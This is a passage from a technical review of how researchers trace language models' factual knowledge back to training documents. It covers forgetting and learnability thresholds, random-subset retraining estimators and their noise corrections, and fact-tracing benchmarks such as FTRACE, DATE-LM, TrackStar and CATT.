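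The log-probability of a fact rose soon after each exposure, then lost part of that gain as the model trained on other text. A single exposure had a measurable effect, and the average immediate gain was largest for passages the model saw only once. Repeated exposures added up despite the forgetting between them, so learning looks gradual at this scale.

These results can still lead to a threshold, because the fitted curves suggest that a model eventually loses the whole gain from an exposure. If each new exposure comes after the previous gain is gone, the gains never accumulate, however long training goes on. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". They offer it as a hypothesis, and warn that the real value may differ from their estimate and may vary between facts. The failure of 3,000 exposures in the biography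 experiment fits both this hypothesis and the capacity explanation.

Because models forget, the effect of a single document depends on when it appears in training. A page about the botanist may noticeably raise the probability of the right birthplace if it appears near the end, but have almost no effect if it appears near the beginning. The seed usually determines the order of the data, so this difference becomes retraining noise in a random-subset test. Timing may also matter in ways that recency doesn't explain. *Position* (2026) cites findings that models memorise most readily 10–20% of the way through training, and treats predicting which sequences a model will memorise as an open problem.

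Exact duplication and batch size also affect how well a model learns facts. Chang and colleagues found that exact copies gave larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by 2,000 steps the two had reached similar levels. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened the estimated learnability threshold, measured in training tokens, by a factor of dozens. Gu and colleagues saw little effect from batch size, but they tested a much narrower range, 256 to 1,024. Retraining with very small batches may still make rare facts harder to learn.

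### Frequency and recall in ordinary text

Real facts vary more in wording, context and difficulty than invented biographies do. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, then used it as training data. They could therefore look up which passages mention both a fact's subject and its answer, and when the model was trained on them. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps.

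The model learned 8% of the facts with only one to ten such passages in the preceding interval and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000, so frequency is far from a complete explanation. The last 20,000 steps produced the highest share of newly learned facts, as expected if the model had less time to forget them, although the best interval differed between kinds of fact. The model may also have guessed a few of the rare facts correctly, since a question about someone's country or religion has a limited number of plausible answers.

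Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 shared passages but had little effect on rarer ones. The exponent from the biography experiment implies that the threshold frequency should fall about eightfold over this range, but many of the rarer facts may have been below the threshold at every size. Longer training may not help with these facts either, because *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports that accuracy on low-frequency facts levels off fairly early in training.

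In other evidence, recall seems to rise much more smoothly with exposure. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of recall was 0.93. This might suggest that each extra document makes the model slightly more likely to know the fact, which would suit additive attribution scores.

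But the probability here is the share of facts recalled at a given frequency, which can rise smoothly even if the model learns each fact abruptly. Suppose each fact has its own sharp threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 documents. The model would recall none of the facts with 10 documents, a third of those with 100, two thirds of those with 1,000 and all of those with 10,000. The share recalled would form a straight line against log frequency, with a correlation of 1, although no fact is ever partly learned. Gradual learning of every fact could produce the same line, so the correlation of 0.93 is consistent with either explanation.

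Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact, using a single document-count cut-off for each language. The best cut-off for English was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction for 82% of the facts. Predicting success every time would do nearly as well, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts. Seven of the errors were facts below the cut-off that the model recalled, and the other 200 or so were facts above it that the model failed to recall. If facts have sharp thresholds, the thresholds clearly differ a great deal between facts, though some of the errors may arise because a document can mention both names without stating the fact.

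Counting documents in one language can also understate k. Liu and colleagues found that the model recalled some facts that were rare in another language mainly because they were common in English. In a random-subset test, the English documents for such a fact would also be supporting documents, so removing every Catalan page about the botanist might not affect the model's recall.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 academic papers and compared the bibliographic details it gave with the real ones. Among the 81 papers that existed, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a bend near 90 citations and near-verbatim recall from about 1,200. Niimi concludes that memorisation is gradual rather than all-or-nothing. However, the model reproduced titles and first authors at much lower citation counts than journal names and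 page numbers, so an overall similarity score could rise gradually even if the model learned each detail quite suddenly. The sample is small, the model chose the papers itself, and citation counts are only a proxy for how often a paper appeared in training.

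## What many random subsets have detected for single examples

Before the LDS existed, researchers used random subsets to measure the effects of single training examples. By retraining hundreds or thousands of models, they found individual images and documents that clearly change what a model does on another input. These experiments are the best evidence that random subsets can reveal a fact's only source, although they used more models, or more passes over the data, than is practical for most tests on language models.

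### Comparing models with and without an image

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, asked whether image classifiers benefit from memorising unusual examples. To find out, they needed the influence of every training image i on every test image j. Leave-one-out retraining would have taken millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained models on random subsets and computed

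influence of i on j = P(correct on j | i in the subset) − P(correct on j | i not in the subset).

Each model helps estimate the influence of every training image, because every image is either in that model's subset or left out of it. The number of models needed therefore depends on the precision required, not on the size of the dataset. If i and j are the same image, the formula measures memorisation, which is how much a model's accuracy on a training image depends on having trained on it.

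Feldman and Zhang used an inclusion rate of 0.7 as a compromise. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect in the full data, but fewer models are then trained without a given image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 2,800 of the 4,000 models had trained on a given image and 1,200 hadn't. The standard error of an influence estimate is then at most 0.017.

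They looked for pairs of images from the same class with an influence of at least 0.15, where the training image also had a memorisation score of at least 0.25.

| Dataset | Models trained | Pairs found | Test images in those pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4,000 | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
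| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

For almost 9% of the CIFAR-100 test images, at least one training image changed the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points or more, and usually only one did. In more than 80% of these pairs of training and test images, the change was below 40 percentage points, so the training image affected the answer without fully deciding it. The larger changes almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

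A direct check also supported the estimates. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. The estimates are less reliable near the threshold. Two separate sets of 2,000 models produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other.

### The same comparison for documents

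Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the estimator to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 hadn't.

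They measured the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. A document's counterfactual memorisation is this share averaged over the models trained on the document, minus the average over the models that weren't. Researchers still work with this definition, for example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

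The scores separate rare text from common text quite well. A report in all capital letters scored 0.65 and a news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, while a templated article about stock options scored 0.036. Rankings from separate groups of 96 models agreed closely, so fewer than 400 models would have been enough to rank the examples.

However, each model made 60 passes over its subset, so including one document meant about 60 exposures to the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation grew steadily with the number of passes. A single exposure might have little or no effect, particularly if the model needs some minimum number of exposures to learn the fact.

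Memorising a document is also different from answering a question about it, so Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of training articles on held-out news articles. Most held-out articles received almost no influence from any single training article. The strongest example they give, with an influence of 0.378, is an article whose exact text also appeared in the training data under a slightly different web address. A training article about a turkey recall had an influence of 0.036 on a differently worded report of the same recall. They saw no relationship between paired texts when the influence was below 0.02.

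The turkey recall is the closest of these examples to a rare fact, but the two reports share some wording. Zhang and colleagues say that high text overlap usually explains the strong influences they found. They suspect, but didn't test, that more capable models would show influence between texts that share only their meaning. So the experiment is good evidence that random subsets can detect one document's effect on nearly identical text, but weak evidence that they can detect its effect on a short question.

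Averaging accuracy over every token in a text probably hides some factual learning too. Suppose the botanist's birthplace takes up two of the 200 tokens in a held-out biography. If the model always gets those two tokens wrong without a certain training document and always gets them right with it, the measured influence is only 0.01. If only the birthplace were scored, the influence would be 1.

### What near-duplicates do to the estimate

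Near-duplicates lower the estimated memorisation score because models trained without one copy have often trained on another. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate.

If any one of k documents is enough, as assumed earlier, leaving out document 1 matters only when the subset also lacks the other k − 1. The estimator then recovers only a fraction (1 − alpha)^(k − 1) of the effect.

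| Interchangeable documents (k) | Inclusion rate 0.25 | Inclusion rate 0.5 | Inclusion rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 56% | 25% | 9% |
| 5 | 32% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Feldman and Zhang's result that most affected test images depend on a single training image shows that single sources exist, but it's a poor guide to how common they are. At their inclusion rate of 0.7, two interchangeable training images would each pass the 0.15 threshold only if their joint effect were at least 0.5. Three interchangeable images could never pass it, since each would have a measured effect of at most 0.09. Single sources would therefore dominate the results even if pairs and triples were common in the data.

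A low inclusion rate isn't always better, because each model trains on less data and may fail for other reasons. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) give examples of this trade-off in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million on random tenths. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a classifier's output from which training images were in its subset, and used the regression weights as attribution scores. The weights from the 10% subsets identified a group of near-duplicates of one test image that the weights from the 50% subsets missed, while for other test images the 50% subsets revealed similar images that the 10% subsets missed.

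Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets suit predictions supported by large groups of examples, while large subsets suit predictions that depend on a few. Models trained on small subsets may misclassify an unusual image most of the time because so much other training data is missing, which makes it hard to isolate the few training images that matter.

### From datamodels to the LDS

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with half-size subsets and enough models, ordinary least squares on right-or-wrong outputs gives the same influences as Feldman and Zhang's estimator, up to a constant factor. Their own regressions use a continuous output and a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and predict retraining results better.

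On new subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99, with each actual output averaged over 100 models. This correlation pools many test images, so differences between easy and hard images contribute to it, but the relationship also held within each of the three images plotted individually. Additive scores can therefore predict retraining very well when they are fitted to hundreds of thousands of models, a number Zhang and colleagues considered infeasible for language models.

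The LDS also uses random subsets, but it takes the scores from an attribution method and uses the retrained models only to check them, which requires far fewer models. Suppose an experimenter trains M models on half-size subsets and records whether each answers correctly. The difference in accuracy between models trained with and without an unrelated document then has a standard deviation of at most 1/√M, or 0.1 for 100 models. An effect of 0.8 is eight standard deviations from zero, so 100 models would be enough even to find the only source of a well-learned fact among a million documents.

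Weak effects are much harder to find. With 100 models, about 7% of unrelated documents, or roughly 67,000 in a million, would appear to have an effect of 0.15 or more by chance. It would take about 1,000 models for a true effect of 0.15 to match the largest chance effects. But if an attribution method has already identified the document, about 180 models would put the same effect two standard deviations above zero.

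### Measured noise and three corrections

The number of models needed also depends on how much the outputs vary with the random seed. Vary and colleagues measured this with 12,000 retrained models for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 each for QNLI (the question-answering task) and WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles). The median ratios of seed variance to subset variance, given earlier, imply the following factors. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by this factor.

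| Dataset | Median noise ratio | Factor with one seed | Factor with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.981 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 |

On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 on the median query would show an observed correlation of 0.24 with one seed per subset and 0.39 with five. The observed value would reach 95% of the true one with 32 seeds per subset. The two language tasks need much less averaging over seeds, at least for the queries Vary and colleagues used.

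Vary and colleagues' first correction estimates the seed variance and subtracts it. Two models trained on the same subset differ only because of the seed, so the differences between them measure the noise. On CIFAR-10, the seed variance is 3.43 times the subset variance. If the subset variance is 1, two-seed averages therefore have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.7. Subtracting the estimated noise of 1.7 recovers the subset variance, and dividing the covariance by the corrected standard deviation removes the attenuation. Vary and colleagues also reproduced the usual five-seed LDS from two seeds per subset, with about 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

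The second correction is for noise in the attribution scores. Averaging a method's scores over several trained models usually improves its LDS, and Vary and colleagues predict the improvement from only a few models. With two sets of scores (five for one noisy version of TRAK), their forecasts for larger ensembles were within 0.008 of the measured value. This reduces the number of models needed for attribution, but not the number retrained on subsets.

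The third correction removes a bias in Spearman's correlation when there are few subsets. For M subsets, the bias is

3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of the subsets two at a time. For normally distributed data with ρ = 0.5, the bias is about −0.09 with four subsets and −0.005 with 100. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Even four subsets gave a relative error of only 3.2%, although this result averages over 2,000 queries and 40 seeds per subset.

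### Whether the corrections work for rare facts

Vary and colleagues didn't test questions about facts, but judging from their formulas, the noise subtraction itself should work for such questions too. It doesn't require normally distributed outputs, and it allows the seed to matter more in subsets that contain the fact than in those that don't.

Converting Pearson to Spearman correlation is less safe, because the conversion assumes normally distributed data but the outputs for a single-source fact form two clusters. In the earlier example of a method that scores only the right document, the converted score would be about 15% too high.

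Averaging over more seeds brought the outputs closer to a normal distribution on CIFAR-10, but further from one on WikiText-2, the language-modelling task. This suggests that the non-normality on WikiText-2 comes from the subsets rather than the seeds. Despite this, the average score was still accurate, perhaps because errors on individual queries are small or cancel out.

A more serious problem arises when the subset variance is too small to estimate. Subtracting the noise can then leave zero or a negative number, and the published algorithm then returns a score of zero. This would happen about half the time for a fact with ten interchangeable sources, because its subset variance is almost zero. The rest of the time, the algorithm would divide a covariance that arose by chance by a very small number, and the score could be anywhere between −1 and 1.

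Facts with a single source can have the same problem if the model learns them unreliably. Suppose the model learns a fact in a fifth of the runs that include its document and never learns it without the document, and the experimenter records only whether the answer is right. With 100 half-size subsets and two seeds each, the estimated subset variance is zero or less about one time in five. The algorithm would then return zero even for a method that had found the right document.

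A zero of this kind counts as a failure in the average. Suppose a method scores 0.8 on 25 facts, and the algorithm returns zero for another 15 because their variance is too small to measure. The average over the 40 facts is 0.5, the same as for a method that scores 0.5 on all of them, even though the first method might be much better.

In their experiments, Vary and colleagues set a floor on the corrected variance, at a quarter of the observed variance, to avoid dividing by very small numbers. The correction can therefore at most double a correlation. This makes the results more stable but leaves some attenuation when the noise is large. For the unreliably learned fact above, a perfect method would reach a Pearson correlation of about 0.89 with two seeds, and a redundant fact would still score close to zero.

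The saving in subsets probably doesn't carry over to single facts at all. Bias was the main source of error in Vary and colleagues' experiments because averaging over many queries had removed most of the random variation. For one query, going from 96 subsets to 32 raises the spread in the correlation due to chance from 0.10 to 0.18, so removing a bias of about 0.01 helps little. Four subsets would be worse still. There is a 12.5% chance that all or none of them contain a fact's only document, which leaves nothing to compare.

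### The queries in recent language-model tests

Most recent LDS results on language models use passages of text as queries, and many use the same few datasets. In Vary and colleagues' WikiText-2 experiment, the queries are 481 held-out documents, and the output is the model's loss on each. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also uses WikiText-2, with 100 half-size subsets, and its output is the total loss on a held-out block of text. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, uses 50 held-out WikiText items and 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses 256 WikiText sequences and a model with only 14 million parameters. Its method reaches an LDS of 0.11 after a wide search over settings.

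Researchers rarely run this kind of test on larger models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed attribution scores for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their LDS results come from the small version of GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they report a measure that needs less compute: they take an extra training step on the highest-ranked examples and record the change in the output.

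*GRASP* (2026) comes closer to factual questions because part of its evaluation uses SciQ, a set of science exam questions. It tests predictions about how useful whole subsets of pretraining data are, and it measures retraining noise by using three seeds on each of 30 subsets. But facts in science exams probably have many supporting documents, and a subset's usefulness for a whole set of questions is weak evidence about any one answer.

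A Wikipedia passage may well contain rare facts, but most of the variation in its loss probably has other causes, as with the long answers discussed earlier. The one-bit projection paper excludes queries with undefined correlations from its average, so they don't count as failures. But this wouldn't exclude facts with many sources, because small differences between retrained models keep the correlation defined even when it is close to zero.

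The GPT-2 experiments on WikiText-2 also start from a pretrained model. If that model learned the botanist's birthplace from a web page, no choice of fine-tuning subset removes the page from its training data. The starting point had a large effect when Feldman and Zhang tried to save compute on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. The number of training images with a memorisation score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because the layers they kept had already learned from every image.

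## Benchmarks that ask for the documents stating a fact

The language-model tests above score whole passages of text, and many start from models that may have already learned the facts in those passages. Fact-tracing benchmarks instead test one fact at a time, and some train the model on facts it has not seen before. These benchmarks don't use random subsets. They score a method by how highly it ranks the documents labelled as stating the fact.

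Labeling the documents that state a fact has advantages when the fact is rare. Retraining on random half-size subsets gives almost no information about a fact with ten interchangeable sources, but a benchmark can label all ten. The experimenter also needs one trained model instead of hundreds. The labels contain no retraining noise, but they don't show which documents the model learned the fact from.

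### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose a method ranks the botanist's two supporting documents 3rd and 40th among millions. Its *reciprocal rank* is 1/3, one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked supporting document. Its *recall at 10* is 1/2, because one of the two documents is in the top ten. A stricter version, *recall at N*, sets the cut-off to the number of supporting documents, so here it is zero because neither document is in the top two. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and benchmarks average them over queries.

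Reciprocal rank suits someone who wants one good source for an answer, because it depends only on the highest-ranked document that states the fact. Someone who wants to find every source needs high recall. Very different results can also produce the same average. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.35 might come from ranking a correct document first for a third of the facts and very low for the rest, or from ranking one roughly third every time.

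### FTRACE and facts the model didn't know

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for this task. They get their ground truth from what they call novel fact injection:

1. Ask a pretrained model a large set of factual questions.
2. Fine-tune it on sentences with labels for the facts they express.
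3. Keep the questions that it got wrong before fine-tuning and gets right afterwards.

The model presumably learned these facts from the fine-tuning sentences, so the sentences that state a fact are its supporting documents.

The real-fact part uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues hide either the subject or the object and train the model to fill the gap. This gives about 1.56 million training examples. The 31,479 queries are short template sentences about the same facts, also with a gap. Fine-tuning mT5-base, a multilingual language model, raised the share of queries with the right answer among the model's top three guesses from 24% to 47%.

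These facts are less rare than the botanist's birthplace. The average query has 83 supporting examples, although several can come from the same sentence with different words hidden. The model may also have known some of the facts already, since its pretraining data included Wikipedia. A fact counts as novel if the right answer was outside the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning, so a model that ranked the answer fourth may have needed little fine-tuning to get it right. The labels can also miss indirect support, because they mostly cover literal statements. For example, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu supports the answer "Hawaii" but may not be labeled.

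The synthetic part removes these doubts. It has 5,000 invented entities, whose names, such as "entity-4", are also written with the number first or in Roman numerals. Akyürek and colleagues linked the entities at random through 37 kinds of relation, such as who wrote what, and paraphrased each relation so that a query shares fewer words with its sources. The model answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. The average fact has 62 supporting examples, so this part doesn't cover rare facts either.

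On real facts, BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, compared with 0.49 for TracIn on the fine-tuned model. On synthetic facts, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Akyürek and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to shared wording, which helps BM25 on real sentences, and to *saturation*, in which the model already predicts an answer well. Its gradient on that answer is then close to zero, which gives a gradient method like TracIn little information for ranking documents.

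On the real facts, TracIn's score rose to 0.62 when Akyürek and colleagues computed it from checkpoints saved during pretraining, before the model had seen any of the fine-tuning examples. This counts against the idea that TracIn was finding what taught the model each fact. The gradients at those checkpoints can't reflect learning from the examples, so they probably reflect similarity between texts. Saturation may explain why TracIn scored lower on the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't explain why it scored so well on the pretrained one.

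To save compute, the gradient methods also ranked a short list for each query instead of the whole training set. The list contained every supporting example, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. Based on average counts, roughly one candidate in six was correct in the synthetic part, so a perfect score there is easier to get than against all 3.2 million examples.

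### Shared words and DATE-LM

BM25's lead on real facts has held up with newer models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) reran a version of FTRACE with 285 facts for *DATE-LM*, their benchmark suite for attribution on language models. Each fact has ten supporting examples, and 5,000 of the 6,708 training examples are irrelevant. They also designed a task in which matching words is less useful. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on both tasks.

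| Task and model | BM25 | Best gradient method | Similarity of internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE rerun, Pythia-1b | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| FTRACE rerun, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| FTRACE rerun, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Swapped answers, Pythia-1b | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Swapped answers, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Swapped answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

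The gap on the FTRACE rerun is far too large to be chance. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average over 285 facts has a standard error of at most 0.03. (BM25 ignores the model, so its scores probably differ between models because Jiao and colleagues keep only the queries that each model answers consistently.)

The swapped-answer task consistently replaces each of 20 chosen answers with a wrong one in half of that answer's training examples. For instance, "Italy" becomes "Canada", so the model learns that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The queries are held-out questions to which the model gives the swapped answer, such as "Canada" for where Pietro Ferrero died. A good method should rank the examples with the same swap first. Apart from the answer, the query about Ferrero shares few words with the sentence about cheese.

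The best gradient method beat BM25 on all three models, which supports Jiao and colleagues' view that shared wording had favoured BM25. But the new task is very different from tracing a rare fact, because no training example states that Ferrero died in Canada. The model has generalised from many examples of the same substitution, about 60 per swap judging by the dataset's size. A method that finds these examples might still fail to find the one page about the botanist.

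### Stating a fact and making it more probable

FTRACE and DATE-LM use fine-tuning sets that are small compared with a pretraining corpus. Tyler Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked at a much larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and ranked every passage for each of 5,415 facts. (The Chang whose team tracked invented facts through OLMo's training is a different researcher.)

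Their attribution method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of a training passage with the gradient of the query. Before the comparison, it

- divides each component of the gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few large components don't dominate
- compresses the result to about 65,000 numbers by random projection
- reduces the weight of directions that many queries share, such as those that reflect the wording of the question template
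- scales every gradient to the same length.

The last step, the scaling, matters most. Long passages tend to have large gradients whatever their content, so without the scaling they fill the top of the list. On C4, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 with neither the scaling nor the correction for shared directions, 0.252 with only the scaling added, and 0.338 with the full method.

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on many subsets was not feasible, so Chang and colleagues devised the *tail-patch*, a test of influence that needs less compute. They train the final model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The score is the average change over the top ten passages for each query.

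The first set of candidates is 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labeled with the facts they state. On average, only 2.5 sentences state a given fact, which is close to the botanist's case. The second set is C4 itself, where a separate language model judged whether a passage states the fact. A manual check found error rates of 11–13% in those judgments.

| Candidates | Documents chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability (percentage points) |
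|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Labels (sentences that state the fact) | – | +0.52 |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| C4 passages | BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| C4 passages | TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 is better at finding documents that state a fact, but the documents TrackStar finds raise the fact's probability more. Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it less than TrackStar's documents did. So a method can score poorly on retrieval and still find documents that affect the answer.

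The TRAK row shows that a short list of candidates can hide a method's faults. TRAK's reciprocal rank was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences. They trace much of the drop to two faults, the kind of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of length scaling.

Many of TrackStar's top passages do not state the fact. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the first passage is about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answers Addis Ababa, perhaps because it associates the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the passage mentions that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results are irrelevant, such as a podcast page about comics for a question about the origins of Cadillac.

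These partial matches were more common for facts that appear less often in C4. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model guesses from names when it doesn't know the person. If they are right, a page about someone else with the botanist's surname might influence the model's answer about the botanist's birthplace more than the page that states it. TrackStar's retrieval scores also rose with model size and training length, which suggests that better models rely more on documents that state the fact.

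The tail-patch has its own weaknesses as a measure of influence. It takes one small training step, so it favors gradient methods, which estimate the effect of such a step. It also measures what the finished model would learn from reading a passage again, which may differ from what the model learned the first time. Suppose the page about the botanist taught the model the birthplace so well that it now predicts the town's name on that page with near certainty. Another step on that page would hardly change the model. A step on an unrelated page where the model gives the town's name a low probability could raise the probability of the town more, so the page that taught the model the fact would get the lower tail-patch score.

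### Varying the number of documents per fact

FTRACE, DATE-LM and the TrackStar experiments differ in their training data, models and queries, so it's hard to tell why BM25 beats other methods on only some of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to change one property at a time. They fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts and vary the number of documents that state each one from 1 to 50.

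In the first of its two tasks, Function Bindings, each fact is the made-up value that a made-up function returns for every input. The function names and values are new words added to the model's vocabulary, so it can't know them from pretraining. A language model wrote the documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries use a sentence pattern ("The output of ... is") that never appears in these documents.

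The main experiments use 50 facts. The table gives recall at N, averaged over three training runs for every method except BM25. Since the number of candidates grows with the number of supporting documents, a random ranking would score 0.02 in every row.

| Documents per fact | Training passes over each document | TRAK | TRAK, wider projection | EK-FAC | Gradient dot product | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
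| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

TRAK and EK-FAC both do much better with one document per fact than with 50, which looks encouraging for rare facts, but the experiment doesn't test facts with both few documents and few exposures. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each fact about 200 times in every row (second column). When a fact had only one document, the model saw that document about 200 times. In ordinary pretraining, it might see the botanist's page once or twice. The candidate list in the first row is also only 50 documents long.

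The drop in TRAK's recall from 0.88 to 0.07 also overstates the effect of redundancy. That version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, as in the original TRAK work. With about 127,000 numbers, recall falls only to 0.51, so much of the drop seems to come from the compression.

Yu and colleagues then added one lookalike document for every supporting document. Each lookalike is a single line that follows the query's sentence pattern and ends in the right value, but names a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to 0.01 or less in every row, and EK-FAC's dropped to between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25's recall stayed high, at 1.00 with one document per fact and 0.89 with 50, because the function's name is a rare word that the lookalikes don't contain.

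Ranking the lookalikes highly may not be entirely a mistake. A line such as "The output of g1(12) is v2" gives no information about the function in the query, but it trains the model to produce v2 after that sentence pattern. So it could raise the probability of the right answer a little, as the page about the other Alemayehu might. The benchmark counts such a line as wrong because the task is to find the source of the fact.

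### Why confident tokens disappear

The evidence for a fact usually takes up a few tokens of a document. Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens and found that the standard methods gave very little weight to the tokens containing that evidence.

Language models train on cross-entropy, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). Differentiating each with respect to p gives −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so the first derivative is the second multiplied by 1 − p. The same factor carries over to the gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ:

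$$\nabla_\theta\left(-\log p\right) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model has learned a document well, it may predict the botanist's birthplace there with probability 0.999. Cross-entropy then multiplies that token's gradient by 0.001. A filler word with probability 0.3 gets a factor of 0.7, which is 700 times larger. The document's score therefore depends mainly on words the model predicts with lower probability, which often have nothing to do with the fact. Log-odds gradients don't have this factor, so the birthplace keeps its weight however high its probability is.

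This is the saturation problem from FTRACE at the level of single tokens. It fits the dot-product column of the table quite well, where recall is lowest after 200 passes over each document. It doesn't explain why TRAK and EK-FAC do much better after 200 passes than after four, so their decline with redundancy must also have another cause.

The second change is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document, because the other tokens in a 250-token document can outweigh a few informative ones. For the gradient dot product on one model, with 50 documents per fact and lookalikes, recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both changes.

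Without lookalikes, log-odds gradients alone raised the dot product's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99. With lookalikes, document length also matters, because the lookalikes are only about 12 tokens long and averaging over all tokens dilutes their scores far less than those of the real documents. Selecting the top tokens removes most of the lookalikes' advantage. Averaged over all of CATT's settings, log-odds gradients and top-token selection together added between 35 and 72 percentage points of recall, depending on the method.

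### Where the repair falls short

Some methods can't use both changes. The usual form of TRAK compresses the gradient of a whole document at once and has no token scores. With log-odds alone and lookalikes present, its recall was 0.85 when each fact had one document and zero when each had 50. TrackStar has token scores but averaged only 0.13 with lookalikes. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar's length scaling favours short documents, but they haven't checked.

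CATT's other task, Rule Routings, is harder for every gradient method. Each fact is a rule for sorting one kind of object into one of two queues. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. The training documents state the rule and list eight worked cases. The query describes a new item, such as a valise, with a combination of properties that no document contains.

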